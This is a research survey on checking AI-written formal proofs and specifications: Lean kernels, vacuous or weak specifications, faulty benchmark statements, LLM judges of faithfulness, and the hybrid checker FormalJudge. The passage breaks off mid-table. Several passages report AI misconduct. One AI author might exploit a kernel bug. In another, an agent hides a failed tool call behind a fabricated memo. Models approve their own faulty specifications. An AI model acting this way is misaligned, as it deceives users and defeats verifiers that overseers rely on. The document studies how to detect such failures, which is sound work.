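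A reader who has found the right theorem still has to check its definitions, which can be long. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. To understand the statement alone, a reader would need to read about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That is a good reason for confidence, but the kernel has not verified that the definitions are right.

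Someone other than the author should check that the code compiles. When Buzzard tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there. He also recommends using a sandbox for AI-generated code, because a Lean file can run programs that delete a user's files.

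Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. Any axiom beyond the standard three needs an explanation, and `sorryAx` in the list means that the proof is unfinished.

**Has a clean, current kernel replayed the proof?** Replaying the proof matters most when the author is an AI system that might have exploited a bug. The check should use a trusted copy of the statement, as Comparator does. Since the Collatz case, it should also include an up-to-date second kernel.

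Authors can make these questions much easier to answer. OpenAI published an earlier set of ten results in August 2026, with papers totalling 249 pages. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file in the release that lists twelve main theorems, where each one is in the Lean code, and which axioms it uses. A reader checking whether the code proves what the papers claim can start with those twelve statements. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had compared the statements with the papers but human reviewers had not.

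## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A proof can be valid and still establish the wrong thing. This Dafny method should return the largest element of a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0:

```
method Largest(xs: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

For [5, 3, 7] the method returns 0 instead of 7, but Dafny accepts it because 0 satisfies the postcondition. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this example in which the condition "at least 0" is called `MaxCorrect`. The name might reassure a hurried reader, but Dafny uses only its definition.

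### How a specification can be wrong

The table shows four faulty specifications of the largest element r of a list xs.

| Specification | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| r ≥ 0 | Too weak: it allows wrong outputs | A function that always returns 0 passes |
| r is in xs, x ≤ r for every x in xs, and r ≥ 0 | Too strong: it forbids correct outputs | A correct function fails on [-5, -2] |
| The two correct conditions, but only for lists that are both empty and non-empty | Vacuous: no input meets the assumptions | Every function passes |
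| r is in xs, and r ≤ x for every x in xs | It describes something else | A function that returns the smallest element passes |

A specification with no postcondition is also vacuous, because it rules nothing out.

Strengthening a precondition weakens the whole specification, because the specification then covers fewer inputs. If the precondition required at least one number in the list to be 0 or more, the faulty function from the first section would pass even with the two correct conditions, since it goes wrong only when every number is negative.

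A specification can be too strong in one place and too weak in another. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes a Java method that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a precondition that excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. The postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter become some upper-case letter, so a method that turned "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. The Java verifier OpenJML accepted the specification.

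In mathematics, the fault may lie in an ordinary symbol with an unexpected formal meaning. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 = 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem in the FormalMath benchmark where this changes the answer. The problem defines two sets, with a and b ranging over the positive whole numbers:

- M contains every number of the form a² + 1, so M = {2, 5, 10, 17, …}.
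- N contains every number of the form b² − 4b + 5, which equals (b − 2)² + 1, so N = {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …}.

The task is to show that N contains all of M and something more. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, so when b is 1, it computes 1 − 4 as 0 and gets 5 instead of 2. It also gets 5 when b is 2 or 3. The formal N is therefore {5, 10, 17, …}, which lacks 2, a member of M. The translation turned a true statement into a false one, so no model can prove it.

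### How common are these faults?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,300 problems. The checks produced 4,833 findings, most of which are only warnings. For example, a checker reports a division when it can't prove that the divisor is never zero, even though the problem may rule out zero in a way the checker can't detect.

The checks produced mechanical evidence of a definite fault for 398 findings. Half of these (199) come from one benchmark, ProverBench, whose files declare axioms that a solver could cite instead of proving anything. Another 79 are counterexamples to the formal statement. Many problems appear in several of the 13 versions, so these counts don't give an error rate.

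Faulty statements can move a model's score in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems whose formal statements were impossible to prove, and two models solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other two. Statements that are too weak can raise the score. One problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but a common Lean version leaves out the equality cases. The AI system Aristotle solved one of Erdős's problems by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the formal statement until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

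In software, Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 solve the HumanEval problems by an existing method, in which the model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked only such things as whether every loop ends and every list index is in range. Most of the programs were probably right, but the evidence for that is HumanEval's basic tests, which 92.6% passed, rather than the proofs.

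The researchers tested only one model, and it may have copied the example in its prompt, which also had no postcondition. The result therefore doesn't show that models generally leave out postconditions. Under a stricter test, only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that used a separately written definition of the requirement. The researchers warn that failing this test doesn't make a specification vacuous, since a postcondition such as `r == 2 * x` fails even if it is exactly right. The test also accepts a named definition that is always true.

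Vempaty and colleagues also built a system, VCG, that enforces the stricter test. They used it on two sets of Rust problems and counted the fully verified programs that failed hidden tests. On one set, 124 of 1,080 failed (11.5%), and on the other, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%). These failures could come from weak specifications or from errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the testing software or the tests. The study doesn't separate these causes.

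A program can also be right while its specification is wrong. On the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them (41%) also had a specification whose precondition was equivalent to the reference precondition and whose postcondition accepted the right outputs and rejected the wrong ones.

Misu and colleagues studied a larger sample of 14,936 Java specifications that OpenJML had verified. Six language models and two older tools that don't use one wrote the specifications. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% both accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs in the tests and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

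The tool with the highest pass rate, Houdini, produced some of the least useful specifications. Houdini generates many candidate conditions from templates, then removes those the verifier can refute. Its specifications passed the verifier for 94% of the methods in one benchmark and 67% in another. But the verifier assumes preconditions instead of checking them, so Houdini kept them all, including contradictory ones. In 90.7% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input in the tests.

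### Specifications that copy a program's mistakes

To verify existing code, a person may give a language model the code and the requirement and ask for a specification. If the code is wrong, the model may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. Wang, Chen and colleagues measured this in October with 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests (*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, 2026). Of these, 903 were wrong, and the prompt didn't indicate whether a program was correct.

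A faithful specification should make the verifier reject a wrong program. When a wrong program passed, the researchers called its specification "misled" if it matched the program's faulty behaviour and "weak" if it was too loose to expose the fault.

| Model | Wrong programs given a faithful specification | Wrong programs verified | Misled | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26%) | 33 (3.7%) | 27 | 6 |
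| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 (25%) | 83 (9.2%) | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 (24%) | 69 (7.6%) | 36 | 33 |

The verifier rejected many other wrong programs for bad reasons, such as another error in the specification. Wang and colleagues labelled the specifications by running them on test cases, and these labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers. They also couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, so more than 26% of its specifications may be faithful.

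A specification copied from the code is easier to prove. For the 500 correct programs, GPT-5.5 wrote specifications that passed in 183 cases when it saw only the code, but in 126 when it also saw the requirement. In one problem, the program must count the cells in a diamond after n steps, where each step adds a ring. The program computes 2n(n − 1) + 1. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification requiring the result to equal that formula, which the verifier proved at once. When it also saw the requirement, it specified how the diamond grows, and the verifier couldn't prove that the formula matches. The successful proof shows only that the program computes its own formula, so a program with the wrong formula could have passed in the same way.

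On these programs, asking a language model to reason in prose worked better overall than asking it to write a specification. HoarePrompt has a model describe in plain language what is true at each point in a program, then judge whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of wrong ones in a subset of 557. Verification with GPT-5.5's specifications accepted 25% of correct programs and 3.7% of wrong ones in the full set. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made the specifications worse.

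### Mechanical tests of a specification

A program can find many of these faults without a language model to compare meanings.

#### Searching for contradictory assumptions

Anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so a tool can look for a contradiction by trying to prove something false. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) adds the line `assert false` at the end of a proof. If Dafny can prove that line, the assumptions can't all be true.

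An early Lean version of a problem in the CombiBench benchmark included an assumption that can never be true. The problem concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b whose smallest period is N. The Lean version assumed that no number below N is a period, but shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, a solver could prove the theorem trivially from this contradiction, without any of the intended combinatorics.

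A failed search doesn't rule out a contradiction, but a single concrete input that satisfies every assumption does.

#### Searching for counterexamples

When the original theorem is true, a counterexample to the formal statement reveals a translation error. The number 2 is a counterexample to the FormalMath statement about M and N.

Another CombiBench problem is to prove that 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints between pairs of them. The first Lean version didn't require the 997 points to be different, and if they are all in the same place, there is only one midpoint.

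A search for counterexamples can't detect a statement that is true but too weak. For example, if a method always returns 0, the statement "it returns at least 0" has no counterexample, even though it is weaker than "it returns exactly 0".

#### Running the specification on right and wrong outputs

For the input [5, 3, 7], a good specification of the largest element accepts 7 and rejects 0, 3 and 8. The postcondition r ≥ 0 accepts all four, which shows that it is too weak.

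Misu and colleagues turn this idea into four scores, so that a low score shows which part of a specification to change and in which direction.

| What the test tries | What the specification should do | Fault if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that the program handles normally | The precondition accepts them | Precondition too strong |
| Inputs that make the program fail | The precondition rejects them | Precondition too weak |
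| Correct outputs | The postcondition accepts them | Postcondition too strong |
| Altered outputs, such as the correct number plus one | The postcondition rejects them | Postcondition too weak |

The correct outputs come from running a reference program. For each test, OpenJML tries to prove that the specification accepts the values and, separately, that it rejects them. If neither proof succeeds, the test doesn't count.

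Testing only the postcondition can be badly misleading. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct output and rejected every incorrect one in their tests. But its precondition rejected every input the program was supposed to handle.

A failed test is more useful if it shows which requirement the specification missed. In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model break a task into single requirements and write tests for each one. Lean then tries to prove or disprove the specification with each test's values filled in, and a language model decides only the tests that Lean can't. In one example, the task is to find the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for ties. A specification that accepts 2 for the list [1, 2] fails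 the test for the tie rule, so the model repairs only that part.

Coding agents can use such scores while they work. Misu and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, access to their four scores. On tests it had not seen, the share of tasks with an adequate specification rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, also wrote adequate specifications more often, but fewer of its specifications passed the verifier, because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove.

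The scores are only a rough guide. Two experienced Java programmers reviewed 100 specifications for adequacy, and the scores matched their joint verdict in 67 cases.

#### Changing the program to see whether the proof still passes

Mutation testing makes small changes to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. If a changed program behaves differently but still passes the verifier, the specification allows both behaviours.

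Silva and colleagues describe a gap in the specification of IronFleet, a verified system that runs across several machines. A machine may receive the same request twice and should carry it out only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Earlier researchers exposed the gap by disabling the code that recognised duplicates and finding that the system still passed verification.

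A common summary is the mutation score, the share of changed programs that the verifier rejects. Misu and colleagues computed it with 33 changed versions of the Java method that swaps upper and lower case:

| Specification | Mutation score |
|---|---|
| No conditions at all | 0.09 |
| The language model's faulty specification | 0.36 |
| An exact postcondition | 0.94 |

The score ranks the three specifications correctly but doesn't show what is wrong with the faulty one. The exact postcondition can't score 1 because two of the changed programs behave like the original. The empty specification scores above 0 because the verifier failed to prove a routine safety check in some of the changed code. Such accidental rejections are common. In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27% of rejections happened because the postcondition ruled out the changed program, while 32% were timeouts.

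#### Testing whether two different outputs are allowed

If a task has exactly one correct output for each input, its specification should allow only one. Let P(x) mean that x is a valid input, and let Q(x, y) mean that the postcondition allows output y for input x. The test is then to prove

for every x, y and y′: if P(x), Q(x, y) and Q(x, y′), then y = y′.

The postcondition r ≥ 0 fails because it allows both 0 and 7 for the input [5, 3, 7]. The two correct conditions for the largest element pass, for the reason given in the first section.

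Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some valid input. Their tool, DafnyCert, first tries to prove that a specification is strong by generating a small method that calls the program twice on the same input and requires the results to be equal. Dafny analyzes each call using only the program's specification, so it can prove the results equal only if the specification forces them to be.

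If that proof fails, DafnyCert modifies the program and keeps the versions that still satisfy the specification. It then uses Hypothesis to search for an input where the original and a modified version give different outputs. Anyone can confirm that the specification is weak by verifying both programs and running them on that input.

One method in their collection calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap is wider than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum gap of 1, the original program returns 462. DafnyCert replaced the whole program with one that returns 0, and Dafny accepted it. The benchmark that includes this method had labelled the specification "strong".

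Mistaken labels of this kind were common. A coding agent and the researchers completed the cases that DafnyCert couldn't, so all 3,910 methods had a certificate showing whether the specification was strong or weak. A language model had labelled one benchmark, and 252 of the 359 single-method files it labelled strong (70%) had weak specifications. People had labelled the other, and 19 of the 185 specifications they called strong (10%) were weak.

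Proving the formula shows only that each valid input has at most one allowed output. A specification passes trivially if no input satisfies its precondition or no output satisfies its postcondition. Silva and colleagues therefore also require a program that meets the specification, which shows that every valid input has an allowed output. They search for contradictory assumptions as well.

Some good specifications don't satisfy the formula because the task has several right answers. A route planner may return any of several shortest routes, and a search may return the position of any matching item. A compression program may produce any file that decompresses to the original, and a random-number generator should give varying results. A looser formula works for some of these tasks. For example, the designer of a route planner can replace y = y′ with the condition that y and y′ have the same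 length.

### Who decides what was meant?

If someone asks for the largest element, a specification of the smallest is wrong but still passes the test for two outputs. Silva and colleagues found a real case, a specification that allowed exactly one behaviour, but not the one the task described. Each of these mechanical tests compares the specification with its own logic, a program or a set of examples. If those contain the same misunderstanding, the specification passes.

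Comparing a specification with a trusted reference has the same weakness. CLEVER, a benchmark for verified code in Lean, includes a reference specification for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. It seems meant to require a result of 0 when a is 0, and 2 × result / a = h otherwise. Because a pair of brackets is missing, both requirements apply only when a is 0. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the correct area is 3, but the reference would also accept 999. Nair and colleagues show that GPT-5.6 Sol's specification correctly requires 3, so a strict comparison with the reference would mark the better specification wrong.

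Test examples can contain the same error. Ye and colleagues get the expected outputs for their tests by running a reference program, which was sometimes written by a language model. If that program is based on a misreading of the task, a specification based on the same misreading will pass the tests.

The tests can still make a person's part of the work much easier. Few users can tell from a page of Dafny whether a specification is complete, but anyone can judge a specific case, such as whether a ladder whose only rung is 463 units up needs more rungs.

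## Can a language model judge whether a formalisation is faithful?

A mathematics textbook states that any non-empty set of real n × n matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. A GPT-5.2 agent translated this into Lean by assuming that whenever A and B are in the set, so are AB and A⁻¹. Mathlib defines A⁻¹ as the zero matrix when A has no inverse, so the set that contains only the zero matrix meets every assumption without containing the identity. The formal statement is therefore false, even though it looks like a correct translation.

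In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), two LLM judges graded this translation from 0 to 10. GPT-5.2 gave it 6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 10. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

A search for counterexamples could catch this error because the error makes the formal statement false. But many unfaithful statements are true, and the only way to find the fault is to compare them with the original claim. No mechanical checker can do this, because the original is in ordinary language and a checker needs both statements in a formal language. A person or an LLM judge must therefore make the comparison, even when a proof assistant checks everything else.

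### How judges compare a statement with its source

The simplest method is to have the judge read both versions and grade how well they match. Zhang and colleagues accept a translation if it compiles and both of their judges give it at least 9 out of 10.

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeanScorer, which checks a formalisation one condition at a time. A language model splits the original problem into its premises and conclusions. Another model call then compares each part with the Lean statement and rates it a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major inconsistency. A single major inconsistency reduces the total score to 0, while minor ones lower it gradually. The user chooses the score needed to pass.

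A judge can also translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compare the result with the original, but this can hide the error it is meant to find. An accurate back-translation of the matrix statement would again read "closed under products and inverses", which matches the textbook.

Yu and colleagues tested all three methods on problems from China's college entrance exam. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, were 0.92 for LeanScorer, 0.85 for a direct verdict and 0.65 for back-translation. *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) also found LeanScorer closer to human labels than a direct verdict from the same model. However, LeanScorer sometimes reported a major inconsistency when a correct translation had turned one condition into several Lean assumptions.

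The choice of model may matter as much as the method. Zhang and colleagues had three people review the AI system Aristotle's translations of 59 textbook statements. Their pair of direct judges agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 translations, while LeanScorer agreed on 45. But LeanScorer ran on an older DeepSeek model, so the result doesn't show that direct verdicts are better in general.

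A panel of judges helps little here too. Across all the systems Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations and Gemini also accepted 1,309 of them, so requiring both judges to agree removed only 17.

### Comparing a statement with a trusted reference

If people have already checked one formalisation of a claim, a proof assistant can compare others with it. Someone proves in Lean that the new statement and the checked one imply each other. Both statements are formal, so Lean's kernel can check the proof without a judge.

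This test accepts far too many pairs of statements as equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) gives the example of two facts in Mathlib, that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational. To prove "if 5 is prime, then √2 is irrational", one can ignore the assumption and use Mathlib's proof about √2. The converse can be proved the same way, so Lean accepts the two statements as equivalent. The same is true of any two theorems that a prover can prove separately, so the test becomes less useful as provers improve.

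BEq tests whether two formal statements are equivalent, and it restricts the proofs it accepts. It assumes one statement and searches for a proof of the other, first with a library search and then with a language model limited to eleven of Lean's proof commands. It also checks that the proof mentions the assumed statement. BEq+, described in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), replaces the language model with a fixed set of strategies.

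Neither version fully avoids the problem. Some of the permitted commands can finish a proof from library facts alone, and a proof can mention the assumed statement without needing it. *AIProver* (2026) points out that BEq+ can accept a special case of an easy theorem as equivalent to the whole theorem. BEq+ accepted 54 of the 100 non-equivalent pairs that Li and colleagues assembled to test such weaknesses.

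Their own method, SemantEq, allows only four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic of a statement
- rewriting part of it with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library
- changing variables
- weakening it, for example by dropping part of the conclusion

A program checks these steps in the proof object that Lean's kernel receives, to determine whether the proof actually used the assumed statement. SemantEq accepted none of the 100 pairs. On 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, a collection of translated textbook exercises with human labels, it also accepted no non-equivalent pairs and recognised 65.6% of the equivalent ones. BEq+ recognised 61.8%, and 10 of the 238 pairs it accepted were not equivalent.

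A language model can search for proofs that two statements are equivalent, as long as a program decides which proofs to accept. With two of the four prompts that Li and colleagues tried, a model proved both directions for about 40% of the non-equivalent pairs. The proofs were valid, but they did not show that the statements meant the same thing. Once a program audited the proof steps, none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs passed, and 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs passed with the best prompt.

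A failed search for a proof of equivalence doesn't show that two statements differ. Zhang and colleagues ran BEq on 183 pairs of translations that their judges had accepted, and it confirmed 113 as equivalent and left 70 undecided. The reference formalisation may also be wrong, as CLEVER's was for the area of a triangle. Somebody still has to check the reference against the original claim, but only once, however many translations are later compared with it.

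### How often judges are wrong

Of the 59 translations by Aristotle, 53 compiled. Only these test the judges, because Lean had already rejected the rest.

| | Most reviewers said faithful | Most reviewers said unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges accepted | 44 | 2 |
| At least one judge rejected | 3 | 4 |

Nearly all the translations the judges accepted were faithful, but partly because Aristotle made few mistakes. The judges accepted two of the six unfaithful translations, and six is too few to estimate the false-acceptance rate reliably.

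The GPT-5.2 agent made more errors. Of its 227 translations of textbook statements, 87% compiled but only 58% satisfied both judges. The human reviewers agreed with 54 of the 67 rejections. More translations compiled when the agent could see Lean's error messages, but translations that the judges rejected made up nearly half of the increase.

A judge's rejections become less informative as translators improve. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found real translation errors in only four of them. The review misses about one error in six, and Claude was partly reviewing its own work. But Lean, which doesn't depend on the reviewers, proved the two models' translations equivalent in nine cases where GPT-5.2 accepted one and rejected the other.

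The cause is the same as in code review, where false alarms accumulate once most programs are correct. Zhang and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 10% of unfaithful translations and rejects 10% of faithful ones. They calculate that 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are when 1% are unfaithful.

False rejections can also introduce errors if a model revises whatever the judge rejects. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) analyse systems that stop as soon as a formalisation passes every check. They prove that a correct first draft can end up wrong only if some check rejected it by mistake. The model then revises a correct statement, and the checks may miss any error it adds.

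### Judges and evidence from the kernel

A judge can consider any difference in meaning, while a kernel can confirm only certain faults. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 1,527 Lean statements labelled for faithfulness, most of them model-written translations of textbook exercises. The judge was Qwen3.5-122B, and the mechanical evidence came from searches for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and assumptions that a proof didn't need.

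The judge's verdict matched the label 84.5% of the time. Adding the mechanical evidence to its prompt made no real difference (84.0%), mostly because the judge had already flagged the same statements without it. Its accuracy varied greatly with the material and was much lower on a set of graduate-level statements.

| | LLM judge | Kernel evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level statements flagged as unfaithful | 78 of 143 | 8 |
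| Flags that matched the human label | 40 (51%) | 7 (88%) |
| Share of all unfaithful statements flagged, across the whole collection | 87% | 8% |

On the graduate-level statements, the judge found far more of the faults than the kernel evidence did, but about half of its flags were false alarms. The kernel evidence was usually right but rarely available, because most of the unfaithful statements were true and consistent but didn't match the textbook. A misplaced quantifier is a typical example. A counterexample or a contradiction is therefore a good reason to reject a statement, but a flag from this judge only justifies having someone read it. The study used one open-weight model, and a stronger judge might raise fewer false alarms.

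### Running specifications on examples

For software, running a specification on examples can expose errors that a judge overlooks. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write specifications in Verus, the solver-based verifier for Rust, for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Their evaluator first tries to prove that a specification gives the right verdict on each test case. If that fails, it compiles the specification into an ordinary Rust function and runs it.

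The test cases include Codeforces "hacks", inputs that contestants wrote to break each other's solutions. Some hacks are invalid inputs, which the precondition should reject. Others are valid inputs on which someone's program gave a wrong answer, and the postcondition should reject that answer. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted every valid input and correct output for 77% of the problems, but the share fell to 58% when they also had to reject every invalid input and wrong output. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 78% of the problems.

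Agarwal and colleagues then asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but had failed a test, a false-acceptance rate of 25.7%. Each of the 49 handled at least one specific input wrongly. A model that wasn't checking its own work might have done better.

Tests can miss errors too. In *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026), an LLM judge approved seven wrong specifications in a set of 188. Random property tests caught two of them and missed the other five.

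### Judging whole Lean and algebra files

Judges face a harder task when a model chooses which theorems to state as well as how to write them. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a Python program and requires them to write a Lean version of it, state theorems about it and prove them. Codex, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, always produced files that Lean accepted as well-formed. But when a judge compared their theorems with human-curated ones on a scale from 0 to 1, both averaged about 0.10. None of the five systems tested averaged more than 0.156.

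A low score may mean that an agent proved something true but different from the reference, such as a weaker property. The scores also depend on the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Miranda and colleagues did not test it directly against people, but they did test another judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, against labels from five human raters. The correlation was 0.61, but the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, was about 0.38. Neither correlation measures whether a judge is too harsh overall. The study therefore gives good evidence that well-formed files often lack the intended theorems, but only a rough estimate of how often.

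The Ramanujan Challenge was a public call for proofs of ten research-level formulas in number theory. It received 228 submissions, with more than a million lines of code. For *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the code, a mixture of Lean and computer algebra, as correct, partial or seriously flawed. The models agreed with human experts 54.2% of the time, the same rate they would have reached by always giving the experts' most common verdict.

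Agreement rose to 63.3% when the models also received the output of a pipeline. In this pipeline, programs ran the Python code, built the Lean code, and listed any `sorry` placeholders and added axioms. Language models then summarised the written proof and the code separately and looked for conflicts between the summaries. Wrong acceptances fell from 23.6% to 11.7% of all verdicts. These figures cover incomplete calculations as well as unfaithful Lean statements, so they don't measure errors about meaning alone. The human experts also used AI summaries and Codex for parts of their review, so their verdicts were not fully independent of language models.

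### Is a statement easier to judge than a proof?

A proof assistant can greatly reduce the judge's task but can't eliminate it. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem fits on one. In the Ramanujan Challenge, the Lean expert worked without AI summaries because reviewing Lean was easier and quicker than reviewing the other code. One careful review of a statement also serves for every later attempt to prove it, so people can spend more time on that review.

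But a short statement can still be hard to judge. The matrix example takes a few lines, and only a reader who knows how Mathlib defines inverses will see the error. Axiom's statement about finite simple groups depends on thousands of lines of definitions. A model that can solve a problem may also still specify it wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve, in Python, 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

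The judge has the least to check when a claim uses only familiar definitions that many people have already checked, as Fermat's Last Theorem does, and the most when a single model writes the definitions, the statement and the proof.

### What human reviewers add

When a claim's wording is unclear, a reviewer can ask the person who made it what they meant. This matters even for textbook statements. Of the 227 that Zhang and colleagues used, 18 were false as printed or had lost some context when the researchers extracted them. A translator can keep the error or correct it, and somebody has to decide which to do.

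Reviewers can also disagree about what a faithful translation has to contain. One Lean statement included the condition that a map is one-to-one but left out the condition that it preserves multiplication, which the map's type in Lean already guarantees. Both LLM judges gave it 10, but only one of the three reviewers accepted it. On the translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, pairs of reviewers agreed only 70–75% of the time. In *Beyond Gold Standards*, Zhang, Valentino and colleagues (2025) asked two people to rank three formalisations of each of 100 statements. Their rankings were identical for 38% of the competition problems and 22% of the more advanced exercises.

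Some human labels are wrong. Che and colleagues flagged 47 statements by finding counterexamples or contradictory assumptions. People had wrongly labelled two of these as faithful, although both are false when n is 0, a case the reference statement excludes. After reviewing ProofNetVerif's labels, Li and colleagues reduced the number of pairs counted as equivalent from 471 to 369, out of 1,303. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* found problems in 16 of 188 human-curated reference specifications. An LLM judge's measured accuracy therefore partly reflects labelling errors.

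Mechanical evidence can help reviewers avoid such errors. ProofPatch lets a reviewer change a statement and see what happens. In one of Che and colleagues' examples, a function moves a number into the range from `lo` to `hi`, and a theorem states that the result never exceeds `hi`, assuming that `lo` is at most `hi`. When the reviewer removes this assumption, the tool finds that `lo` = 1 and `hi` = 0 can give a result of 1, so the assumption is needed. In a similar theorem about the lower limit, the original proof still works without the assumption. The reviewer rejects that theorem because its plain-language description doesn't mention the assumption.

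An approval can also go out of date when somebody changes a definition that the statement uses. ProofPatch records the definitions behind each approval and sends the approval back for review if their formal content changes. Che and colleagues simulated 12,898 approvals across 229 pairs of successive versions of Mathlib files. The tool sent back 118, and comparing only the statements' text would have missed 78 of them.

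## Can claims in ordinary language be split between a solver and a judge?

Many claims are only partly formal. Whether an AI agent booked the trip a user asked for depends on prices and dates, which a program can compare, but also on what the request meant. In a hybrid checker, a parser or a language model turns the text into small facts, and a solver determines whether those facts satisfy a set of formal rules.

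### Checking a trip booking

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, present a hybrid checker for the records that agents leave of their actions. In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on a budget of $800 and adds that if the trip includes a flight, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. FormalJudge checks the booking in four steps:

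1. A language model works out which facts matter: whether there is a flight, the total cost, the budget, the arrival date and the check-in date.
2. A parser reads the facts that the booking tools returned in a fixed format, such as the prices and dates. A language model extracts the rest from the text.
3. The system writes the rules in Dafny. The total must not exceed the budget, and if there is a flight, the check-in date must not be before the arrival date.
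4. Dafny passes the facts and rules to the solver Z3. The cost rule holds, since 750 ≤ 800. The date rule fails, since there is a flight and 15 March is before 16 March. FormalJudge therefore rejects the booking.

An LLM judge reading the whole record might miss the one-day mismatch. The solver can't miss it if both dates are right.

But the date rule is weaker than the user's request. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, but the rule only forbids an earlier start. A booking from 18 March would pass and leave the traveller without a room for two nights. The rule should require the two dates to be equal. The solver can't detect this mistake because its input doesn't include the request.

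FormalJudge handles questions about honesty in a similar way. In one test, an agent had to read a briefing on media ethics and summarise its three most contentious dilemmas. The tool for opening the file returned an error, but the agent wrote a polished memo about three dilemmas anyway. A language model then answered yes-or-no questions about the record. According to its answers, a tool had failed, the agent had given a substantive answer, and it had not told the user about any problem. One of FormalJudge's rules counts that combination as deception, whereas a plain LLM judge called the agent honest.

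### How much of the gain comes from the solver?

Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on the records of seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model. They compared it with the same model judging directly and with a version that could write and run Python code to check the record. The table shows average accuracy across the seven agents.

| Benchmark | Plain judge | Judge with Python | FormalJudge |
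|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (harmful actions) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench (users' constraints) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers (made-up results) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

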